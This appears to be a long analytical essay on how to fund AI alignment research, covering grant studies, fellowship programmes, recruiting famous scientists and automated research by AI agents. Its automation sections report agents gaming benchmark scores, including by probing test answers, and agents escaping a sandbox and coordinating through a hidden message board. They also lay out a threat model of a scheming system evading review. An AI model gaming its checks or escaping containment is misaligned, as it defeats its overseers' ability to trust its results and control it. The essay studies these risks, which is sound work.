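Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. Part of the gap was because the losers stopped applying. Winners who applied also succeeded more often, at 44 per cent compared with 25 per cent for losers. Bol and colleagues think reviewers may treat the first grant as a mark of quality. Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that whoever has will be given more.

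The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Other researchers repeated the analysis with about 110,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. They found that 20 per cent of applicants just above the funding line won later funding, compared with 18 per cent of those just below it. In their data, early winners did better mainly because they applied more often, and reviewers did not seem to favour them.

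In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant from the NIH with those who narrowly won one. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application, and the grants were worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. A single narrow miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by almost 13 percentage points. Those who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but their papers were better cited. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were in the top 5 per cent of their field by citations, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winners.

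Wang and colleagues tested whether the rejected group did better only because its weaker scientists had left. They removed winners with the lowest share of hits until both groups had lost the same proportion of people, and the rejected group still did better. They concluded that failure itself had probably improved some scientists. The replication with six funders suggests a simpler explanation, that rejected applicants are more likely to try again if their recent work succeeded. Removing the weakest winners doesn't fully correct for that.

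The two effects that Wang and colleagues found also roughly cancel out. If 13 per cent of the rejected group leave and produce nothing more, and the rest have a hit rate about a fifth higher, the group produces about as many hits as it would have with the grants. Giving one more grant to a promising young biologist therefore seems to make them less likely to leave science, but it doesn't clearly lead to more important papers.

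An alignment funder might get more than that, since these biologists and Dutch graduates mostly had university support, whereas an independent alignment researcher may have no other income. But the studies also give funders reason to be careful about early selection, because the few people who get grants now will become the mentors and grantmakers of the next few years, and reviewers can't reliably rank the good applicants. Bol and colleagues suggest a cheap remedy: telling rejected applicants how close they came, so that good ones apply again.

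### Age and new ideas

Some evidence supports the belief that young scientists have newer ideas. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. It measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how often later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on. As scientists' careers went on, their papers became less likely to rank in the most disruptive 5 per cent.

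It fell much less for generalists, who had kept moving into new fields. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write a disruptive paper as specialists were early in theirs, although generalists published less. A funder who wants new ideas could therefore look for people who have changed fields, whatever their age. Goodman, for example, took his doctorate in hyperbolic geometry before moving to neuroscience, according to The Transmitter's profile, *Dan Goodman*.

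Disruption is a debatable measure of originality. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that earlier findings based on it may be weak evidence of who does foundational or paradigm-shifting research. The paper still found that several measures declined with academic age, and that those related to disruption declined most steeply. Gingras and colleagues studied 13,680 professors in Quebec and found that their output rose sharply between ages 28 and 40, then more slowly until 50. The most active professors kept up their output until retirement, and researchers over 55 still wrote high-impact papers. Younger researchers score higher on novelty on average, but not by enough to justify turning down a good 55-year-old.

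### How AI safety funds newcomers now

**MATS** is the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. It brings people to Berkeley or London for about 12 weeks and pairs them with mentors from companies, universities and nonprofits. Fellows in recent cohorts normally received a $15,000 stipend, housing and about $12,000 for computing. MATS took on about 100 people in summer 2025 and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Many fellows stay on for another six months or more. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety.

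The **Anthropic Fellows Program** involves a single company and pays a weekly stipend about three times that of MATS, which gives a good candidate a strong reason to choose a company's research agenda over an independent one. For its 2026 cohorts, it offered $3,850 a week for four months and about $15,000 a month for computing. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows when it started in 2025 and has since expanded. Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of its first fellows produced papers and over 40 per cent joined the company.

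The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small grants, comes closest to what Goodman has in mind. It has paid individuals to study alignment, to move into it from other careers and to continue a project after a fellowship. The amounts vary with each person's needs. No one seems to have published a systematic study of what its grantees achieved in 2025 or 2026.

The job figures show that these programmes bring people into the field or keep them there, but they are much weaker evidence about research. MATS and Anthropic accept far fewer people than apply, and many of those they accept would probably have found safety work anyway. An alumnus also counts as a success in the MATS figure whether or not the work is any good.

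Papers are slightly better evidence. Fellows in Anthropic's first cohort led a study of what they called subliminal learning, in which one model passed a liking for owls to another through lists of numbers unrelated to owls. Other safety researchers took the result seriously because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. Newcomers can do notable work within a few months, at least with strong mentors and a company's computers. We don't know whether the fellows would have done it alone, or whether the mentors would have produced as much without them.

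MATS could learn more at little cost by tracking the applicants it almost accepted, as Bol and colleagues did. Independent researchers could then judge the later work of these applicants and of the fellows, without knowing who had been a fellow. No such comparison appears to exist.

### Mentors, jobs and who bears the risk

A large expansion would run into a shortage of mentors. If about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and their number grew by a fifth in a year, MATS's 100 mentors would equal about one in seven of them. The share is lower in practice because some mentors work on policy, but MATS could hardly grow fivefold on the same model. Advocates reply that alumni soon become mentors and that fellows with independent projects need less supervision. The point about supervision is convincing only for fellows who can already judge whether their project is going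 wrong.

Jobs could run short too. A field of 600 that grows by a fifth adds 120 posts a year, while MATS alone trains about 200 people in two cohorts. Some of them return to a doctorate or another job, but that still leaves few posts for people from the other programmes. Coefficient Giving, however, reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its grantees are hiring across the field. Both can be true if employers want experienced researchers and the programmes mostly produce beginners. The hiring also depends on Coefficient's money, so new posts could disappear as quickly as they did after the NIH's boom.

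The risk of failure falls mainly on the researchers. Suppose a funder supports 100 of them, each with a 1 per cent chance of a major result. The funder has a 63 per cent chance of at least one major result, but each researcher has a 99 per cent chance of getting none. Founders backed by venture capitalists are in a similar position, but those who succeed become rich. The funder should therefore pay for some of the researchers' losses, for example by giving six months of support to those who decide to leave. It should also be honest with applicants about their chances.

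Some people in the field, including former grant recipients, think funders have already tried this. Funders paid for many training and transition grants, and no field-changing research has come of them so far. But by the arithmetic above, 100 grants with a 1 per cent chance each of a major result would produce none 37 per cent of the time, so the lack of a breakthrough is only weak evidence against the grants. The critics generally accept this, and would raise the standard for grants instead of ending them.

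Others reply that the grants were a poor test because they were too short and demanded results too early. They would guarantee at least two years of funding, ask for little output at first and treat a convincing criticism of an existing approach as an achievement. Experienced researchers would talk to each person occasionally for a year and judge how the person's thinking had developed. This is much closer to the HHMI model. Funding 50 people for two years at $75,000 a year each would cost about $7.5 million, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

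### Recruiting eminent scientists

The opposite approach is to pay famous scientists to switch fields. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposed a fellowship for people such as Fields Medal winners and champion programmers. Alignment researchers would list the people they most wanted. The opening offer would be $5 million for a year's work, and it could rise to as much as $1 billion for the right person. Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, and payment would not depend on results.

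Colbourn thought the field was young enough for a brilliant outsider to catch up quickly. He also thought a lone genius might be better suited to solving alignment than climate change, because a small group could accept a proof and build it into a single system, whereas people would have to install a new energy source everywhere. This assumes the solution would be something like a proof, which many alignment researchers doubt. He acknowledged that some recruits might end up making AI more powerful. He looked for an institution to run the fellowship and found none, and by the time he published the plan he considered a global moratorium more urgent.

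Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea in a 2022 essay on why he expected AI to end in disaster. He wrote that a funder cannot pay $5 million apiece to "a bunch of legible geniuses from other fields" and expect great alignment work. By "legible" he meant that anyone can see they are geniuses, because they work in fields where people can quickly tell whether a result is right. They may do worse where nobody can tell them they are wrong, and they may not know where the real difficulties lie. The funder also could not tell whether their work was any good.

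Colbourn's answer was to try it and see. Letting alignment researchers choose the recruits would help a little with selection, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's last point. If experts disagree about what good alignment research is, a trial could produce impressive papers and no agreement on whether it had worked.

The few precedents are mixed. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has hired four Fields medallists, but they continued to work on subjects close to their earlier research. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety after readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to do so and Jan Leike made him a serious offer. His best-known result there was a way to hide a statistical watermark in a model's text so that software could later detect that an AI wrote it. The method was clever and potentially useful against misuse,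 but it was not closely related to the question of what goals a system has learned. This is only one case, but it roughly fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a gifted outsider will find a well-defined problem near his own expertise.

A better test began in 2026 with Coefficient's $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. Tsimerman is a number theorist who won the Fields Medal, which goes only to mathematicians of about 40 or younger, so he is eminent but still has much of his career ahead of him. An institute also addresses some of Yudkowsky's objections better than payments to individuals would, because its members can learn the field from one another and Tsimerman can judge mathematical ability far more reliably than a grantmaker could.

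He may find it much harder to judge relevance. Mathematicians are trained to look for problems they can state exactly, and mathematical theory came last in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Even if the survey was unfair to slow work, many people in the field would need convincing. Good early signs would be mathematicians staying beyond a short visit, and researchers outside the institute using its theorems to build or test AI systems. Many elegant results that only other mathematicians read would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

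At $75,000 a year each, the same $10 million would pay for about 65 newcomers for two years. Coefficient could afford to do both and compare them. It could fund a group of young mathematicians with the same access to alignment researchers, then ask people from rival schools to judge both groups' work without knowing who wrote it.

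## Paying for computation and automated research

The same $10 million could also pay for AI agents (language models that can use a computer to carry out long tasks) to do some of the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent about $22 for each hour that an agent worked on an alignment problem. At that price, $10 million buys about 450,000 hours, or roughly 225 years of full-time work, compared with 130 years from 65 newcomers funded for two years each.

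A funder can buy agents' work much faster than researchers' work, though an hour of one isn't worth the same as an hour of the other. New researchers need training and mentors, whereas anyone with enough chips can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. Buying agents' work is therefore close to the row of the headcount model with unlimited supply at current pay. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, do months of human research in hours.

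### Resolution

Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, focuses on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing ideas, running experiments or proving theorems. It started in June 2026 as Sequent, with people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. By August they had nearly 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

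Resolution gets $108 million of the $160 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The money pays for staff, use of commercial language models, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Even 80 people at $500,000 a year each would cost only $80 million over two years, leaving $80 million of the full grant for computing. If Resolution can show that it can explore many lines of research in parallel, it wants to raise at least ten times its first target of $100 million to $150 million.

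Resolution's founders think AI companies' safety work consists mostly of fixing failures after finding them, without knowing when the fixes will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test. One such reason would be a proof that a training procedure's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low as training time and data increase. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to supply them. It hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change how developers train real systems so that the systems come closer to meeting those assumptions.

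Theory is also meant to improve automated research. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can assess, so researchers need a way to discard the bad ones. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for this purpose, and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. It cites AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that machines can now do some of the mathematics.

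Resolution resembles the Manhattan Project in bringing scarce experts together, running several approaches side by side and working urgently. But its grant is less than 1 per cent of the bomb project's cost, no government owns it, and it plans to publish openly unless a result looks dangerous. It also has limited central direction, since research directors report to Irving but have substantial freedom to choose their own topics and staff. Among the 2023-style proposals, it most resembles the alignment institute, at perhaps a tenth of the size.

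Two of Resolution's arguments for a single large organisation don't depend on researchers agreeing about methods. The first is that separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will get through very few rounds if superintelligence arrives in a few years. The second is that companies may share their strongest models only with outsiders who can protect them from theft, and small groups can't easily afford that level of security. The second argument would apply to any programme that relies on automation, though several small organisations could share one secure site.

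### Problems with a score

The strongest evidence for automation comes from problems on which a computer can score each attempt. Wen and colleagues took up the one that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied: a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

(strong model's result with the method − weak model's result) / (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

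Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in total. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours and could invent new methods. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Anthropic's own production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

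In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the improvements together, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark got zero. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

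For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on an additional benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

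Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is clearer, since the agents used about $4 of language-model time an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

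At these prices, a big programme will run out of suitable problems long before it runs out of money. The $24 billion cost of the Manhattan Project would pay for about 1.3 million experiments like Wen's, and nobody has a list of that many alignment problems whose solutions can be scored reliably. Experiments on the largest models cost far more, so the programme could still spend heavily on a few problems.

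Automated research is also unreliable, both across tasks and between attempts at the same task. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested 72 combinations of agents, tasks and reference material. Ten matched or beat the best human method, but eight of those were on the same task, classifying emotions in text. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), the best of three attempts scored 80 while the average was 31. Variation between attempts hardly matters when researchers have a reliable way to score attempts and can keep the best one, but without it they can't tell which to keep.

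### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of language-model time and extra money for chips to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

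Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budgets unspent, so a larger grant wouldn't have helped them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

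Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. Still, the reviews were clear-cut. The team plans to run more tests with stronger models, and its conclusions could soon be out of date.

In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a much larger sample of 152 papers presented as talks at ICLR, another leading conference. They compare the decisions of automated researchers with those of the human authors across 456 attempts. The comparison measures similarity rather than quality, so an agent that found a better approach than the human authors would look worse.

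Wen and colleagues expect people's main job to become designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without finding shortcuts. The shortage of experts would then shift to evaluation design. In autumn 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people were still pivotal in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with the ideas, and that agents were poor at finding where other agents had cheated.

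If agents can do the engineering but lack judgement, experienced researchers become more valuable and beginners who mainly contribute code become less so. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship. It acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, which it says would be unwelcome because new ideas are worth more when machines can test them quickly.

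### Where disagreement comes back

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) divide research into crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. One fuzzy task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a superintelligent one. They argue that alignment involves more fuzzy work than research on making AI more capable does, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system just to see how it behaves.

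Money for computation will therefore go first to problems that already have scores. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for this reason, and set aside harder problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. This is the streetlight effect Wentworth describes, but with far more agents working on the problems that are easy to measure. The agents also searched narrowly. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique, so thousands of agents could add less variety than a few dozen independent researchers.

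A calculation shows why the quality of checking matters more than the number of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of agents' results are sound, and that a check accepts every sound result but also 5 per cent of the unsound ones.

| Results and checks | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Sound share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 results, one check | 10 | 50 | 17% |
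| 10,000 results, one check | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 1,000 results, two independent checks | 10 | 2 or 3 | 80% |

Ten times the computation produces ten times as many good results, but they are just as hard to tell from bad ones. A second check improves reliability much more, provided the two don't fail in the same cases. The better version of Resolution's case for theory rests on this point. Its founders want both proofs and experiments because each can catch errors that the other misses.

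A proof is only as relevant as its definitions, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing those may be the hardest part of the mathematics. They also say their theories will be toy versions of real systems, so even a formal proof will need experimental support. RESI, a new nonprofit led partly by cryptographers, has made precise definitions of safety one of its main products. Researchers who disagree about what alignment means will probably disagree about which definition to adopt. But once they have a proof, they can at least agree on what follows from its assumptions and argue only about the assumptions.

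### How an error could become an accepted result

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving and another founder of Resolution, Jacob Pfau, worry most about honest-looking mistakes. They imagine a series of AI systems in which each one helps people judge whether the next is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. An error could spread as follows:

1. Researchers can't measure the next system's alignment directly, so an agent tests a substitute, such as how honestly the system answers a set of questions.
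2. The agent makes a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test", which tells the system under test what is going on.
3. Reviewers miss the mistake. Developers have trained the agent to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people overlook. The volume of work also puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
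4. Other agents build on the result. If the mistake is in a new way of measuring alignment, it affects every study that uses the measure.
5. Someone combines the studies into an overall safety assessment and treats them as independent when they share an assumption.
6. The developer deploys the next system, which then helps to assess its own successor.

The fifth step can go wrong even if every study is correct. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and ten studies each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.1 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that their results would always agree, they count as one study. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 33 per cent.

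Some of the early steps already happen on a small scale. Wen's agents raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent changed a single answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct test answers. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these, agents reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the checker could miss the same problems as the researcher.

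Kirgis and colleagues had more reassuring results. Their main agents wrote bad papers, but not because of concealment. Some of the assistants that these agents used misreported results, but the main agents caught all five cases the team found. The main agents also abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

A funder could measure how well reviewers catch errors before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. The results would give an estimate to replace the table's guess of 5 per cent, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

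### Whether it could work in time

People who expect automation to help safety research catch up think each generation of AI systems only has to be good enough to help align a slightly more capable one, so no system has to solve alignment in one step. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the many ways this plan could fail, but he still thinks people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment.

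Chen and colleagues offer a first test of that idea. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, close to the released version's 72 per cent. But the early model was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the test covered only the ten known failures. Nobody has shown that the method works for a failure that has no test yet, or that the gains would last through heavy training on other tasks.

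Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because they think an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would be dangerously capable, so developers would have to align it before they could trust its answer. Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this, since their version of the plan fails if the first agent is scheming. Advocates reply that the first agents can be much weaker than that, and that people can check their work. The dispute is therefore about whether agents become useful on the fuzzy parts of alignment before they can deceive the people who check them. So far they are useful mainly on the crisp parts. Using many agents may also be less safe than using one. A study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

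Even if the agents are trustworthy, AI companies can use them to make AI more capable, and that work is easier to score. Suppose agents take over a fraction f of the work in a field and do it almost instantly, while people concentrate on the rest. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If f is 90 per cent for capability research and 50 per cent for alignment research, capability research becomes ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, so alignment falls further behind even though it speeds up. These percentages are made up, but Chen and colleagues have the same worry, because the more serious failures may appear only when agents work for days, and testing each fix will then take much longer than 30 minutes.

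By this reasoning, turning a vague problem into one whose solutions researchers can check may be worth more than buying more agents for problems they can already score. Resolution is trying to use theory to make vague problems checkable. Its founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the agents aren't scheming. They stayed outside the AI companies partly so that they can say so loudly if they find only obstacles.

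## How a large programme could do harm

If Resolution's founders find only obstacles, their funder's money will at least have produced a warning. Other spending could leave the world worse off, a possibility that Jones's model leaves out.

### Agenda lock-in

Agenda lock-in, in which money, jobs and prestige hold a field to one approach even if better ones exist, can happen without anyone suppressing a rival idea. Suppose 60 per cent of a programme's senior staff favour one approach, 40 per cent favour another, and applicants are evenly split. Two randomly chosen senior staff assess each applicant and accept only those whose approach they both share. The majority approach then gets 69 per cent of the first intake. If each intake then chooses the next, the majority's share rises to 84 per cent and then 96 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about which approach works.

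Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of lock-in across 241 subjects, using 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They expected crowded fields to stagnate because overloaded readers would judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and because new ideas arriving too quickly would compete for attention before any could spread.

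The citations fitted both expectations. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most cited papers changed a lot from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.25. In a field with 100,000, it changed much less, with a correlation of 0.74. New papers in larger fields also scored lower on disruption, the citation-based measure of originality.

| New papers in the field per year | Share with a positive disruption score | Share in the most disruptive 5 per cent |
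|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other explanations. Their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* considers the possibility that small new fields explore until they find a fruitful set of ideas that lets them grow. In that case, large fields would have a stable canon because the canon made them large. Chance may also explain part of the difference in rankings, since the top papers in a small field get so few citations that a handful more can reorder them. A fixed canon also doesn't always mean stagnation. Molecular biology has kept advancing even though its most cited paper has been the same since 1982.

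This evidence concerns the number of papers, regardless of who funds them, so a thousand independent grants could crowd a field as badly as one central programme. Alignment is still a small field. The 6,442 papers in Roytburg and Miller's study cover several years and include AI ethics, so alignment belongs near the top row of the table. Thousands of research agents could quickly add enough papers to move it down the table.

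Opponents of big programmes more often cite research on team size. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Disruption fell with each additional team member. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small ones more often went back to older and less popular ideas. In a University of Chicago news article, *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and pay for many smaller, "largely disconnected" efforts.

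Researchers have since argued about whether the effect is real. The disruption score of a paper is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A long reference list automatically lowers the score. If each reference has a 5 per cent chance of being cited in a later paper that cites the original, that later paper has a 23 per cent chance of counting towards B when the original has five references, and a 79 per cent chance when it has 30.

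Because large teams list more references, Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, deleted references at random until papers by teams of every size had lists of similar length. The pattern then reversed, and larger teams scored as more disruptive. They also built a new index by scoring each paper against one reference at a time and averaging the results. The mean on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also identified Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs far better than the old index. But a paper with a thousand citations will usually score higher against any single reference than a paper with five, so the new index may partly measure popularity.

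Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the original result in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They found that large teams look more disruptive only in the first few years, and that small teams are more disruptive when citations are counted over ten years or more. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tried 60 defensible ways of analysing papers from 2000 to 2005. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of them, but the difference was hardly large enough to matter. Going from two authors to seven lowered the score by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with a difference of 30 per cent between a typical author and one in the top tenth.

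Team size is therefore a weak argument against a Manhattan-style project. It is also partly irrelevant, because a programme with 2,000 staff can still write its papers in groups of three. The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* notes that the effect Wu and colleagues reported already appears as teams grow from one to ten people, which is a difference in size between groups within a laboratory.

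Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to showing cause and effect in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leading figure was alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the speciality, while other researchers published over 8 per cent more. The other researchers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

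Early deaths have little to do with the state of a field, so the deaths probably caused these changes. Few of the scientists had been running grant panels or journals when they died, which suggests that outsiders had mostly stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader. The study can't show that the dead scientists' ideas were wrong. Still, if prestige alone can keep people out, a director with prestige and most of the field's money could keep out more.

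Several competing teams inside one programme would help with the problem if each team had a protected budget and chose its own staff. In the hiring example, the split between the two approaches would then stay at 60 to 40. It would also matter who could close a team down. The bomb project's leaders, for example, nearly dropped all but one of their methods in 1942. But competing teams would not help an approach that the programme never admitted, so some of the field's money and jobs would have to stay outside the director's control.

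### Capability spillover

Hammond's plan would deliberately produce spillover, because the government would train models beyond what companies find worth paying for in order to study them. In his Foundation for American Innovation post, he also argues for this because companies have little incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that are easier to interpret but perform worse, and because they can't safely train a powerful model to misbehave. He thought training one to misbehave would be a useful way to learn how such systems fail.

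Suppose a company will eventually build a system of this kind, and that its chance of causing a disaster would be 5 per cent without the plan but 3 per cent with what the government learns. The plan then lowers the total risk only if the government's own model has less than about a 2 per cent chance of causing the disaster first. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why secure conditions aren't enough. The experiment has to add less risk than it removes, and officials would have to judge whether it does before they had studied the model.

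The programme's staff could easily misjudge how well they had contained a model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web reports that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. Hammond's air gap would be a stronger barrier than a sandbox, but it wouldn't stop thieves from copying the model or staff from connecting a machine that should stay offline.

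The same incident is also evidence that people learn things from powerful models that they might not learn from theory. But a company had built those agents for its own reasons, and outside investigators could study the incident without training a model. A safety programme with good access to company models could get much of the knowledge Hammond wanted without adding to the danger. But it would give up the years of advance warning, which is the strongest part of his case.

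That warning has also become more expensive. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so a few billion dollars would have bought a model far beyond it. OpenAI alone is now on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, much of it on computing, so a government would probably need tens of billions to stay years ahead.

Spillover can happen by accident too. Alignment researchers helped to develop training on human feedback, which made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions of people. Advocates of a large programme can reply that it would add very little to what companies already do. If a tenth of a $1 billion programme also advanced capabilities, and a quarter of OpenAI's roughly $80 billion in spending went on research, the spillover would equal 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's research spending alone. That reply is convincing for routine testing and security work, but much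 less so for new training methods, which can have effects out of proportion to their cost, as human feedback did.

### Racing and the concentration of power

A government that calls its programme a Manhattan Project encourages people at home and abroad to see it as a race. Gibbons writes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things and that the nuclear comparison has prevailed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* uses the same logic. Hammond chose the comparison because the wartime project tried to master the bomb and did not try to slow its development.

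The Manhattan Project was racing against Germany, which had already dropped out. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. That was six months before the American budget reached $500 million. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the only scientist known to have done so for reasons of conscience. A project justified by a rival's progress therefore needs someone to keep checking on the rival, and the authority to stop if the threat turns out to be false.

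Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people may use to harm millions. But nuclear weapons are not released to the public, so policies that worked for a few guarded warheads may not suit a product that anyone can use.

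*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research nonprofit Forethought, is the fullest analysis of central control. It compares one project to build AGI with several competing ones. A merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could partly do the same, and competitors sometimes make each other more careful. Pooling the companies' chips might also give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, bureaucracy might slow the American project until the lead was gone, and a government that had promised to beat China would find it hard to pause.

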